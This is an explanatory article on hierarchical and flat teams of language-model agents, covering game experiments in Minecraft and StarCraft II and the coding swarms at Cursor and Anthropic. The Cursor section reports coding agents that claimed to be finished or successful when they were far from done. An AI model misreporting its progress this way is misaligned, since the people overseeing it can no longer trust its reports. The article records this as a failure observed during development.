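# Hierarchical and negotiating teams of language-model agents, and the co-evolution of attackers and defenders

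## What a team of language-model agents is and how it can be organised

A team of language-model agents is a group of AI programs that work on a common task and exchange instructions, results or arguments. In some teams one agent gives orders and the others carry them out, while in others the agents have equal standing and settle their plans by argument, voting or bargaining. Companies use such teams for research and programming. Researchers have also put them into games, negotiations and simulated crises, where the agents may face opponents that change their methods in response.

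A team of agents is built from language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. A language model on its own answers a question and stops, but it becomes an agent when other software lets it act repeatedly, through tools or messages, towards a goal. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an agent as a model using tools in a loop. Suppose someone asks an agent what a town's bus service costs. The model writes a search query, and the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the model's text. The model then outputs a request for a budget document, and the loop continues until it produces an answer instead of another request. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists what builders usually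 add to the model, namely a profile that sets the agent's role, a memory, a way of planning and a set of tools.

Memory matters most for teams. A model can work only with the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Bădică and colleagues describe the window as the agent's short-term memory and point out that a fact supplied there affects only the current session and does not change the model. An agent therefore has no record of another agent's work unless that work reaches its own window, even when both run on the same model.

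### Why people build teams, and what each added agent costs

An agent's context window fills up on a long task. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent saved its plan to an outside memory because the software cut off text once the window passed 200,000 tokens. A single agent also tends to do one thing at a time. Anthropic's example is a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. This takes dozens of searches, which a single agent runs one after another even though few of them depend on each other's results. Several agents can search at once. Each fills its own window with the pages it reads and passes on only the few lines that matter, so the other agents don't see what it left out.

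Coordination overhead is the extra computation or messages that a team uses compared with one agent on the same task. In Anthropic's own data, an agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many as a chat. These figures suggest that a team used a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent, but this is rough, since people may well have given the teams harder work.

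Some of this overhead comes from briefing agents. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's documentation for an experimental feature of its programming tool Claude Code, warns that token costs rise in proportion to the number of agents, while the gain in speed falls off beyond a certain point. A new team member loads the project's general files but not the lead agent's conversation, so the lead has to write down anything else the newcomer needs. Instructions that lack detail waste money. When the lead agent in an early version of the research system told its subordinates to look into the semiconductor shortage, one researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 and two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Early agents also distracted one another with too many updates. The lead agent in that system could not proceed until every member of a batch had finished,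 so the slowest agent determined how long it waited.

Some work can hardly be divided among agents. If each step needs the result of the step before, a second agent has nothing to do until the first is done.

### Four organisations and one small task

A report on a town's bus service might have one part on the routes, one on the costs and one recommending changes. The recommendations should depend on the other two parts, and this dependence causes problems.

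The simplest arrangement uses **independent agents**, which never communicate. A person or a short program gives each of them one part. Each agent decides alone how to write it, sees nothing of the rest, and the program pastes the three texts together. This is fast, and it keeps overhead low. But the agent that writes the recommendations has not seen the budget, and may propose a night service that the town cannot afford. (One can also give the whole report to all three agents and choose the best version. That buys some protection against a bad draft, at the price of doing everything three times.)

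In a **chain**, the first agent writes about the routes and passes its text to the second, which adds the costs and passes both to the third. The third agent can then base its recommendations on real figures. Whoever builds the chain fixes the order. Each agent decides about its own part and sees what earlier agents have passed on, and the last agent's output is the report. However, no two agents work at the same time, and the first agent never receives what the third one noticed. If the first agent miscounts the routes, the others will probably build on the mistake.

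In a **flat structure**, agents have equal authority and coordinate directly. The three agents read each other's drafts and agree on who writes what and how to merge the parts. If the agent working on costs finds that two routes closed last year, it can tell the agent working on routes immediately. Because no agent has the authority to settle a disagreement, the team needs a rule for doing so, such as a majority vote or a deadline after which the latest draft stands. Without one, the agents can keep arguing while the user pays for it.

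In a **command tree**, every agent except a single root takes orders from exactly one agent above it. For the bus report, this adds a fourth agent, the orchestrator, which divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The other three agents are workers, which carry out their assigned parts and command no one. Each worker sees its instructions and its own material. The orchestrator sees all three results, though not necessarily the material behind them, and can send the recommendations back with the cost figures attached. It also settles disagreements between the parts. The weak point is that all three workers may do good work on the wrong task if the orchestrator misreads the request. Larger trees have middle layers of agents that both take and give orders.

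Which of these performs best is a matter for measurement, and depends on the task.

### Counting the links

One argument for command trees is that they need fewer communication links than flat teams. If any two of n agents may need to talk, a flat team has n(n − 1)/2 links, because each agent has n − 1 possible partners and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Anderson (2000) gives the totals for human programmers in a set of university lecture notes: one link for two people, three for three, six for four and 21 for seven. In a tree, every agent except the root has exactly one link upwards, which makes n − 1 links. Ten agents therefore have 45 links in a flat team and 9 in a tree. An eleventh agent adds ten links to the flat team and one to the tree.

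The comparison makes trees look better than they are. It counts links rather than messages, and a flat team of ten may not use all 45 links. It also ignores how the links are distributed. With one orchestrator and nine workers, all nine links meet at the orchestrator, whose context window has to hold every report. Adding a middle layer reduces this load. A root with three agents below it, each with two workers, still has ten agents and nine links, but the root receives reports from only three agents. However, if all messages follow the tree, a question from a worker in one branch to a worker in another has to travel four links, and every agent on the way may shorten or garble it. A low link count also doesn't show that a team is well organised, since a chain of ten agents has nine links too and ten independent agents have none.

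### Who commands and who talks to whom

Messages in a command tree need not follow the lines of command. In Claude Code's agent teams, for example, one session leads for the whole life of the team, no other member can take over, and members cannot set up teams of their own, according to Anthropic's documentation. Yet any member can message any other by name, and one that has finished a task can take the next free task from a shared list without being told to. A team of ten, including the lead, therefore has nine lines of command but up to 45 pairs of members that can message each other. The lead's authority is also limited, since a member can refuse the lead's request that it shut down if it explains why. Claude Code also offers "subagents", for which the main agent manages all the work and receives the results. These are closer to a pure tree, although some of them can message each other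 too.

Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, draws the same distinction and extends it by describing a layered team along five axes. Control is about who makes decisions, and ranges from a single agent at the top to no leader at all, with many mixtures in between. Information flow is the direction information travels, which can be down as orders, up as reports, or sideways between colleagues. Delegation is about whether the designer fixes each agent's role in advance or the roles emerge during the work. Timescale is how quickly agents at each level work; commonly, upper agents plan for hours or days while lower ones react within seconds. Communication structure is the set of channels between agents, which may stay fixed or change, for instance when workers attach themselves to a new leader after the old one has failed. It differs from information flow because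 one fixed set of channels can carry both orders and reports, so knowing the channels does not tell us which way the information mostly goes.

Moore is an independent researcher who takes many of his examples from power grids and oil fields, and he acknowledges that his axes are not entirely independent of one another. He offers a vocabulary for describing designs but does not test which ones work. The vocabulary is still useful, because calling a team "hierarchical" describes its control and leaves the other four axes unspecified.

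### Two older ideas

Much of this predates language models. Bădică and colleagues complain that recent work often borrows the terms of earlier multi-agent research without understanding its principles well, and so risks solving the same problems again. Two of the earlier ideas apply directly to command trees.

The contract net protocol is a procedure for sharing out work among networked computers. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), a computer with a task to give away announces it, and computers that are free and suitable send bids. The announcer becomes the task's manager and awards the contract to the bidder it rates highest, which becomes the contractor. The contractor may split the task and announce the pieces, becoming a manager in turn, so a hierarchy forms as the work proceeds. A computer can manage one task while working as a contractor on another.

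Moore classifies the contract net as centralised control because a single manager allocates each task. Smith insists that control is distributed, since no computer is designated a manager in advance. Moore is describing a single contract, which has a manager and a subordinate, while Smith is describing the whole network, in which no computer has lasting authority.

The other idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In the early 1990s, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* divided a single learner into levels of managers and sub-managers that follow two principles. Under "reward hiding", a sub-manager earns its reward for doing what its manager ordered, even if the order was a mistake. Otherwise it earns nothing, even when its actions serve the manager's own goal. Under "information hiding", a sub-manager has no access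 to the task its manager received from above, and the levels above have no access to the detailed choices made below. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) applied the scheme to a manager with several workers acting at the same time, where only the top manager receives the reward for the task itself.

The parallel with language models is loose, since an orchestrator normally steers its workers with written instructions and does not train them with rewards. But Dayan and Hinton also identified a trade-off that applies fairly well to language models. Although hiding information reduces what each part has to deal with, a sub-manager that was told the higher purpose could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. Similarly, a worker told only to list the bus company's costs might list them differently if it were also told that the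 town wanted to save money.

### Conflict, redundancy and rivalry

A **conflict** is a state in which agents' beliefs, goals or actions are incompatible. For example, two Claude Code agents that edit the same file will overwrite each other's changes, even if they share a goal, such as fixing the same bug.

**Negotiation** is an exchange of offers and arguments by which agents with different goals seek an agreement, as when a buyer's agent offers to pay sooner if the seller's agent lowers the price. Smith uses the word more broadly, for a local process without central control in which information passes both ways, each party judges it from its own point of view, and the parties reach agreement by mutual selection. This includes parties that share an overall purpose but view it differently. In his example of a vehicle-tracking network, managers try to select sensors spread across the whole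 area, while each sensor tries to select the nearest manager.

**Redundancy** means having several agents do or check the same work so that one failure is less likely to spoil the result. Two agents might add up the bus company's costs separately while a third compares the totals. The duplicated searches on the semiconductor shortage were not useful redundancy, because nobody had planned to compare them. Even planned redundancy protects less when agents make correlated errors, which are mistakes they tend to make together. Two agents running on the same model may misread the same table in the same way, and comparing their totals would not reveal the error.

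The remaining terms concern agents on opposing sides. In **co-evolution**, two or more parties each improve against the others' current behaviour. For example, a spammer rewords its messages to get past a filter, the filter learns the new wording, and the spammer rewords them again. In **escalation**, each party answers the other with a stronger or more harmful action, as when one state expels a diplomat, the other closes an embassy, and the first moves troops to the border.

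People unfortunately use "arms race" for both co-evolution, in which the parties become more capable, and escalation, in which their actions against each other become more severe. Two chess programs can train against each other for months and become far stronger without their actions becoming any more severe. Two agents that learn nothing can move from complaints to threats to attacks in an afternoon, using only abilities they already had. The two processes can occur together, for instance if an attacker responds to better defences by developing more destructive methods. But this requires some party to have a harmful option and some reason to take it, and evidence that both sides are becoming more skilful does not establish either.

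## Command trees in Minecraft and StarCraft II

Games are convenient for testing command trees because the software records how long a job took and who won. In Minecraft, players gather materials in a large open world and build with them, so a team mainly has to divide up work. StarCraft II adds an opponent, and each player has to run an economy and an army at once while seeing only part of the map.

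### One leader in Minecraft

In *S-Agents*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) put several language-model agents into Minecraft and asked who should be allowed to give orders to whom. They started from a "graph of agents", an unusual flat structure in which every agent can command every other.

The problem is command cycles, in which an order passes from agent to agent in a loop. In one example, an agent was ordered to craft a wooden pickaxe and passed the job to a second agent, which also passed it on, and no agent made the pickaxe. Agents also behaved erratically when several others gave them orders at the same time.

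Chen and colleagues therefore moved to a command tree with a root agent and a single layer of workers, which they call leaf agents. Leaf agents can talk to one another but can't give each other orders. A leaf can tell another leaf where it found iron, for instance, but can't order it to dig there. Orders can no longer travel in a circle, and no agent has two superiors who might contradict each other. An order can still clash with an agent's surroundings, as when the root tells an agent to mine iron while a zombie is attacking it. To deal with this, each agent reduces its messages and observations to a single objective before planning its actions.

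Chen and colleagues timed teams with three workers mining 50 stones. A chain took 29.0 minutes, the graph 9.3 and the tree 7.5. These runs did not test the cure for command cycles, because the graph team used GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, and the cycles did not occur with that model. The tree was 1.8 minutes faster than the graph, but it had a root as well as its three workers and went through more rounds of planning per agent (3.8 against 3.0). Its workers ran on a weaker model, though, because it used GPT-4 only for the root's planning and for judging progress.

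A single agent mined the 50 stones in 6.5 minutes, faster than any team. Chen and colleagues explain that stone lies just below the surface almost everywhere, so one agent can dig it quickly, while a team finishes only when its slowest member does. Teams did better when they had to search. Four agents collected 50 logs in 5.1 minutes, while a single agent took 10.2. Iron is hard to find, and when the task was to mine 50 pieces, one, two and three agents all failed to make progress for over 40 minutes, but four finished in 15.3. Once one leaf agent had found iron, the root agent gave it the whole job. I would not rely on the exact times, since three agents took longer than two to collect the logs (8.5 minutes against 7.1), which suggests that luck changed the results by a minute or more.

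### Waiting for the slowest agent

A team also needs a rule for when its members work. In a chain, agents work one after another, while Anthropic's research system worked in rounds, each lasting until its slowest agent finished. *S-Agents* runs its agents asynchronously. Each agent is a separate process that reports to the root as soon as it finishes and gets its next order without waiting for the others.

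Chen and colleagues describe round-based working but give times only for the sequential and asynchronous teams. They claim that asynchronous working improved the time by a factor of 6.25, but this figure seems to come from a mistake in their table. The table gives 29.0 minutes for the sequential team and 4.0 for the asynchronous one, and (29.0 − 4.0) / 4.0 is 6.25. Elsewhere in the paper, 4.0 is the number of planning rounds in the chain, and the asynchronous tree took 7.5 minutes. With 7.5 minutes as the asynchronous time, the sequential team took about 3.9 times as long.

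Chen and colleagues also use the corrected figures to compare the chain with the tree. The same pair of measurements is therefore their evidence for both the tree and the asynchronous schedule, and it cannot show which of them saved the time. Waiting also cannot fully explain the slowdown. Three agents that each mine a third of the stones, one after another, should take about as long as one agent that mines them all, plus some time for each to make its tools, but they took more than four times as long as the single agent.

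### Advisers and a planner in StarCraft II

In *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025) built HIMA, a tree of agents for StarCraft II with three specialised agents at the bottom and a Strategic Planner at the top. Each specialist proposes what to build and train over the next three minutes but does not move any units. The planner turns their proposals into one plan.

The specialists learned from recordings of professional games. Each time a professional gave a command, Ahn and colleagues recorded the state of the player's own side and all the commands from the next three minutes. This produced about 200 examples per game, and nearly 40,000 in total for the Protoss, one of StarCraft II's three playable races. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote a short rationale for each sequence of commands.

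Ahn and colleagues next sorted the games by the armies that the winners built. If a player had nᵢ units of type i, and each takes up wᵢ of the limited supply, that type's share of the army is

rᵢ = nᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼwⱼ

A clustering procedure sorted the games into three groups per race, according to each unit type's share of the army's total supply. For example, an army of ten units that take up two supply each and five that take up six each is 40 per cent the first type and 60 per cent the second. In one Protoss group, armies relied on flying Carriers and Void Rays, while in another they centred on Zealots and High Templars, which fight on the ground. Each group of games provided the training data for one small language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

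During a game, each specialist sees its own side's resources, units and buildings. The planner, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, also sees what is known of the enemy. It identifies where the specialists' proposals agree and conflict, settles the conflicts by comparing the reasons given, and considers whether to keep ideas that only one specialist proposed. It then writes a single plan, divided into what to do immediately, soon and later, and ordinary game code carries out the commands. When more than ten enemy units come into view, the planner drops the plan and asks the specialists for new proposals. It also records failed commands to avoid repeating them.

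HIMA mostly played against StarCraft II's built-in computer players, which have ten difficulty levels. Only levels 8 to 10 have unfair advantages, such as extra vision or resources. Ahn and colleagues ran 50 games per level in each match-up, starting at level 4. As Protoss against Zerg, HIMA won 82 per cent of games at level 7, 68 per cent at level 8 and 16 per cent at level 10. The best earlier system in the comparison won 25 per cent at level 7 in the same match-up.

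HIMA was much weaker with the other races, winning between 0 and 14 per cent of its level 7 games as Zerg and between 0 and 10 per cent as Terran. Ahn and colleagues suspect that Terran armies need finer control of individual units, which HIMA leaves to simple rules. If so, good high-level planning could not make up for poor control of the units.

HIMA also won all ten games against each of three earlier language-model systems. Ten games is a small sample, since a system with a 20% chance of winning each game would still lose all ten about 11% of the time.

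In a game of about 20 minutes, HIMA called its models 11 times, for a total of 247 seconds. TextStarCraft, an earlier system that asks a model for actions at short intervals, made 636 calls that took 7,695 seconds, or more than two hours. Each HIMA call took nearly twice as long (22.5 seconds against 12.1), so the time saved comes from planning three minutes at a time, which a single agent could also do.

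Ahn and colleagues then changed parts of the system and played Protoss against Zerg again. The last row below is based on 50 games per level, and the other rows on 20.

| Arrangement | Wins at level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One larger agent (7 billion parameters), no planner | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| The same agent with the planner | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Three specialists grouped by opening moves, with the planner | 10% | 0% | 0% |
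| Three specialists grouped by pace of development, with the planner | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| Three specialists grouped by army, with the planner | 84% | 82% | 68% |

The jump from 20 to 82 per cent at level 7 is far too large to be luck, and the three specialists together have fewer parameters than the single agent. But the tree alone does not explain the gain. The third and fifth rows use the same tree, yet one wins no games at level 7 and the other wins four in five. They differ only in how Ahn and colleagues divided the training games. In the weaker version, they divided the games by opening-move tags that website users had applied inconsistently, and the resulting specialists had no clear differences in style. That version did worse than a single agent with no planner.

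The number of specialists also mattered, though its effect was uneven. The win rate at level 7 was 20 per cent with one or two specialists, 70 per cent with four and 75 per cent with five. A cleaner test of specialisation would give the planner three copies of one general agent, keeping the number of advisers constant while removing the differences between them.

### Slow planning and fast action

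A language model that takes 20 seconds to answer cannot dodge a shot, so in games speed alone is reason enough to separate planners from workers, as builders of coding agents also do. *Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and extreme case. A person discusses a battle with a language model, which writes one plan before the battle begins and never revises it. The plan gives each of up to 2,000 units a target position and a behaviour tree, a short hand-written program that checks conditions in order and picks an action. In one example the model counted ten bridges where there were nine, but its plan for defending them still won.

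Later systems keep the language model involved during play. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) built a shooting game for two teams of two. A team wins by holding a zone for eight seconds in total. The language model Gemma 3 acts as commander, and about twice a second it assigns each of its two players one of four skills: go to the zone, fight, defend the zone or retreat to recover health. Separate programs that are not language models, each trained by reinforcement learning on one skill, then control each player's movements 12.5 times a second.

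Hösch and colleagues played 1,000 games for each pairing of three systems. The language-model team won 67.0 per cent of its games against players that had learned the whole game as a single skill, and lost 19.2 per cent. Against a team that used hand-written rules to choose among the same four skills, it won 46.4 per cent and lost 51.5 per cent. Hösch and colleagues call these two teams "statistically equivalent", because a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.103). That claim is too strong, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The rule-based team beat the single-skill players even more often, winning 72.2 per cent of games, so a language model was clearly not necessary for the gain over them.

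Nine of the 15 people who played against all three teams picked the language model as the most human-like, though its average rating was only 2.8 out of 5.

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) applies the same split to StarCraft II. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra makes the plans, and a fast model below it, called JEV, picks one action at a time from a list of legal ones. GPT-6 Astra takes a median of 27.6 seconds per plan, while JEV responds in a median of 0.422 seconds. The game continues while GPT-6 Astra plans, and if a new plan is late or invalid, the old one stays in force.

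Without the planner, JEV spent an entire 20-minute game on a single base. A second base costs 400 minerals, and the software listed only actions that JEV could afford. JEV kept buying cheaper things, and its savings never rose above 335 in the recorded observations, so the second base never appeared on the list. In the full system, the planner, GPT-6, can set a second base as a goal, and the software then hides less important purchases until JEV has enough minerals. In one game, GPT-6 set this goal at 1:34 and JEV ordered the base at 2:57. The goal works by changing JEV's options, so JEV doesn't need to understand why saving is worthwhile.

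The evidence for the complete system is limited. It won one game at level 5, one at level 6 and two at level 7, and lost one at level 8. A system that won only half its games at level 7 would still win two in a row one time in four. JEV without the planner played one full game, at level 2, and ran out of time. Between the two versions, Ma and colleagues also improved the descriptions of the available actions and the code that executes them, and they acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of planning. HIMA had already beaten level 7 in most of its games as Protoss against Zerg. The estimated cost was 3.71 dollars per win, 96 per cent of it for GPT-6.

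Small battles provide more data, with 105 for each version. Adding the planner raised the average share of enemy units destroyed from 16.5 to 37.7 per cent, but wins rose only from 3 to 7. Units still got in each other's way despite sharing a plan. The game rejected 500 healing orders because another healer was already treating the same target. In 378 later decisions, a unit could have chosen a different target, but in 243 of them it chose the rejected one again.

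### How much of the gain comes from the tree?

The best way to test a commander's effect is to remove only the commander. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*. In their StarCraft II system, a planner writes orders in plain English and an executor turns them into game commands. Verifiers check the output of both and send back mistakes for correction. Shen and colleagues removed the planner, the verifiers or both, and played 60 games at level 7 with each version.

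The full system won 55 per cent of its games. It won 40 per cent without the planner, 37 per cent without the verifiers, and 1.7 per cent, a single game, without either. Adding the planner therefore raised the win rate by about 35 points when there were no verifiers, but by only 15 points when there were. That smaller gain is 33 wins against 24, and chance would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in ten. The system could get much of the planner's benefit from the verifiers instead. Their effects differed, however, because removing the verifiers cut the share of valid commands from 48 to 19 per cent, while removing the planner barely changed it.

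Training made a difference of similar size. Training the complete system further on its own best games, without changing the chain of command, raised its result at level 7 from 55 to 73 per cent.

Other comparisons change more than the chain of command. In the shooting game, the language model saw the state of both its players, whereas each single-skill player saw only its own surroundings. The single-skill players killed about two opponents for every death but still lost most of their games, so their weakness was in working together to hold the zone. A shared view of the game might have fixed some of that weakness without a commander.

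Comparisons between whole StarCraft systems are even harder to interpret. Besides having a tree, HIMA differs from TextStarCraft in its training games, the length of its plans and the armies it builds. The training games alone account for some of the gain. When Ahn and colleagues replaced TextStarCraft's training data with their own, a single agent of the same size went from winning no games at level 6 to winning 25 per cent. EpicStar, the system in Wu and Hu's *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2025), won 30 per cent of games at that level, compared with TextStarCraft's 8 per cent, and its main addition was a working memory.

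## Two hierarchies in real use: Cursor's coding agents and Anthropic's shop

Outside games, some of the most detailed accounts of command trees come from companies that built them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried several ways of putting hundreds of coding agents to work on one project. Anthropic put a second agent in charge of one that was running a small shop. Almost all the figures below are the companies' own. Neither company ran a controlled experiment, since each changed its models, tools or instructions along with the chain of command.

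### From a shared file to a tree of planners

Cursor's project was a web browser. Wilson Lin, an engineer there, first asked a single agent for a detailed plan, then repeatedly told it to keep going. Lin recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026) that the agent lost track of what it was doing and often reported success when it was far from done. But it could write good code in small pieces, so he looked for a way to divide the work.

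In the first team, all the agents had equal roles. Each looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress there. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the software required an agent to take a lock before changing the file and release it afterwards. Only one agent could hold the lock at a time. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that agents held the lock for too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

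Cursor then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, in which agents don't wait for a turn. Any agent can read the file at any time, but the software rejects an agent's change if the file has changed since that agent last read it. If two agents both read version 7 and one claims a task, its claim creates version 8. When the other tries to write its own claim, the software rejects it because it is based on version 7, and the agent has to reread the file and choose again. This works well when collisions are rare, because only the agents that collide lose time.

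Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress. He blames the lack of a hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard problems. That is plausible, because a large change overlaps with more of the other agents' work than a small one, so an agent that avoids collisions will also tend to avoid large changes. However, he gives no measurements of this.

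Equal agents don't always fail in this way. Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 equal agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These agents also used locks, but each task had its own lock file, so two agents competed for a lock only if they tried to take the same task. Cursor's agents, by contrast, all needed access to one file, whatever they were working on.

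Carlini's team of agents stalled when it reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that the agents could look for different bugs in different files. He had also written the tests that showed the agents what to fix next, and he gave some agents special duties, such as removing duplicated code. Carlini therefore did much of an orchestrator's work himself, although none of the agents was an orchestrator.

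Cursor gave that work to agents. In its first hierarchy, a planner laid out the approach and an executor handed out tasks to workers. Once the executor had finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. According to Lin, this solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker did, and a plan made at the start could not adapt to what the workers discovered.

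Cursor next merged the planner and the executor into one agent that worked continuously, and dropped the judge. This agent had to plan, explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was finished. At odd times it stopped running workers. It also did the work itself and claimed to be finished before it was. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs.

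The final design is a tree of planners and workers. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. If part of the project is large enough, the planner creates a sub-planner for that part, and the sub-planner can create more sub-planners. Each worker takes one task, carries it out on its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. When a worker finishes, the software sends the worker's report to the planner that requested the task. The report covers what the worker did and any concerns, surprises or departures from the plan. The planner can then issue new tasks without waiting for other workers to finish.

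The planners divide the work but, unlike a typical orchestrator, do not combine the results. Cursor originally gave that job to an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes. With hundreds of workers, finished work piled up, so Cursor removed the integrator and let workers merge their own changes. The system later peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, which would have left a single integrator about 3.6 seconds for each. If it had taken longer than that, adding workers would only have lengthened the queue.

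Lin's two accounts differ slightly on the order of events. The January post describes sub-planners and a judge as parts of the same design, but according to the later one, the judge was removed before sub-planners were added.

### The browser and its critics

Cursor announced the browser, called FastRender, on 14 January 2026. The company said its agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin told the independent researcher Simon Willison (2026) that about 2,000 agents were working at once at the peak.

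Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous programmer reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and Cursor had not published build instructions or identified a working version. The programmer conceded that Cursor never explicitly claimed to have a working browser, but argued that its screenshots and talk of "meaningful progress" gave that impression.

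Cursor soon added build instructions. Willison (2026) followed them on 19 January and got a browser that ran, as he describes in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. It displayed Google's home page and his own website legibly, but with obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near the search button. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, had written that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*), which seems about right.

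In his interview with Willison, Lin said Cursor had never intended the browser for real use and had tolerated errors on purpose. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor therefore let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon after. Lin says the number of errors stayed small and steady.

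But a program can have a steady number of errors and still hardly ever compile. Suppose 5 per cent of commits break something and each repair takes five minutes. At 1,000 commits an hour, agents would cause 50 breaks an hour, and about four would be awaiting repair at any moment. So Lin's account could be true and the critic could still find 100 broken commits in a row. Lin now thinks such a project needs a separate clean version, for which an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it before release.

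Cursor had also described the browser as built "from scratch", which was not quite true. The agents used existing libraries, such as Taffy for page layout, where Lin thinks they should perhaps have written their own code. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because it needed an engine immediately and other agents were still writing one. Lin blames his instructions, which did not say what the agents had to write themselves. For a later run he listed the libraries they must not use.

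The critic then built a competing browser with a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for FastRender. Both browsers are written in Rust, but the critic's used no outside Rust libraries, and it displayed Willison's website almost correctly. The comparison is not fair, because a skilled programmer directed that agent throughout, while nobody could steer Cursor's agents once they had started. Still, it makes the million lines of code much weaker evidence of what a large team can do.

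### The redesigned swarm

In July 2026, Lin admitted in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software". Cursor had since redesigned its system and compared the old and new versions on a task with a clearer measure of success. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no internet access and could not see the original code or the tests, which contain millions of database queries with known answers.

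Cursor compared the old and new versions on four combinations of models, giving both versions the same models and amount of time. After four hours, the new version had passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests, depending on the models, and the old version between 11 and 77 per cent. All the new version's runs eventually passed every test.

The old version had trouble with merge conflicts, which arise when agents make changes to the same part of a file that the software cannot combine. With Grok 4.5 as its model, it made 68,000 commits in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new version had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In January, Lin wrote that conflicts were minimal and that workers could handle them. By July he had decided that workers were bad at this because they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor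 now sends conflicts to an agent that wrote neither change. This brings back part of the integrator's job, but changes that don't conflict no longer have to wait for it.

Two planners in different branches would also build the same component in different ways. The old Grok run ended up with three packages for handling database queries. A tree doesn't prevent this by itself, because each planner sees only its own branch. Cursor now instructs planners to make sure that no two branches have to decide the same question, and it has agents record design decisions in shared documents.

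These results show that one tree of agents worked better than another. Lin reports no graded run by an agent working alone, so we can't compare a tree with a single agent. Cursor also changed the prompts, the reviewing, the handling of conflicts and the software that stores the code at once, so it is hard to know which change mattered. Lin suspects that reviewing contributed a lot.

The choice of models greatly affected the cost. A run with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Much of the saving came from using fewer tokens, since the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion and the mixed run 2.6 billion. These token counts come from chart figures in *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, an article in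 The Decoder that attributes the saving almost entirely to prices. Composer is Cursor's own model, so the company has a commercial interest in the finding that cheap workers are good enough.

### How much of the gain is extra computation?

Anthropic compared a team with a single agent when it built its research system in 2025. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers did 90.2 per cent better on an internal test than Opus 4 alone. The wording suggests that this is a relative improvement, which a rise from 30 points to 57 would produce. Anthropic does not publish the two scores or the test questions. The choice of questions matters because the team did best on broad searches that divide easily into parts.

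The team probably also used far more computation. Anthropic does not report how many tokens either side used in the internal test, but its teams typically used about 15 times as many as a chat and nearly four times as many as a single agent. Almost any system would probably do better with that much more computation.

Anthropic agrees that this is most of the explanation. It analysed results on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. But this was a different test from the one that measured the team's gain, and the analysis measured how closely scores followed token use, not the effect of giving a single agent more tokens. It therefore doesn't show that computation produced 80 per cent of the gain. Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved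 performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

A single agent may also be unable to make good use of a larger budget, since it has only one context window. If so, the team's advantage comes from computation, but a single agent could not have obtained it just by running for longer.

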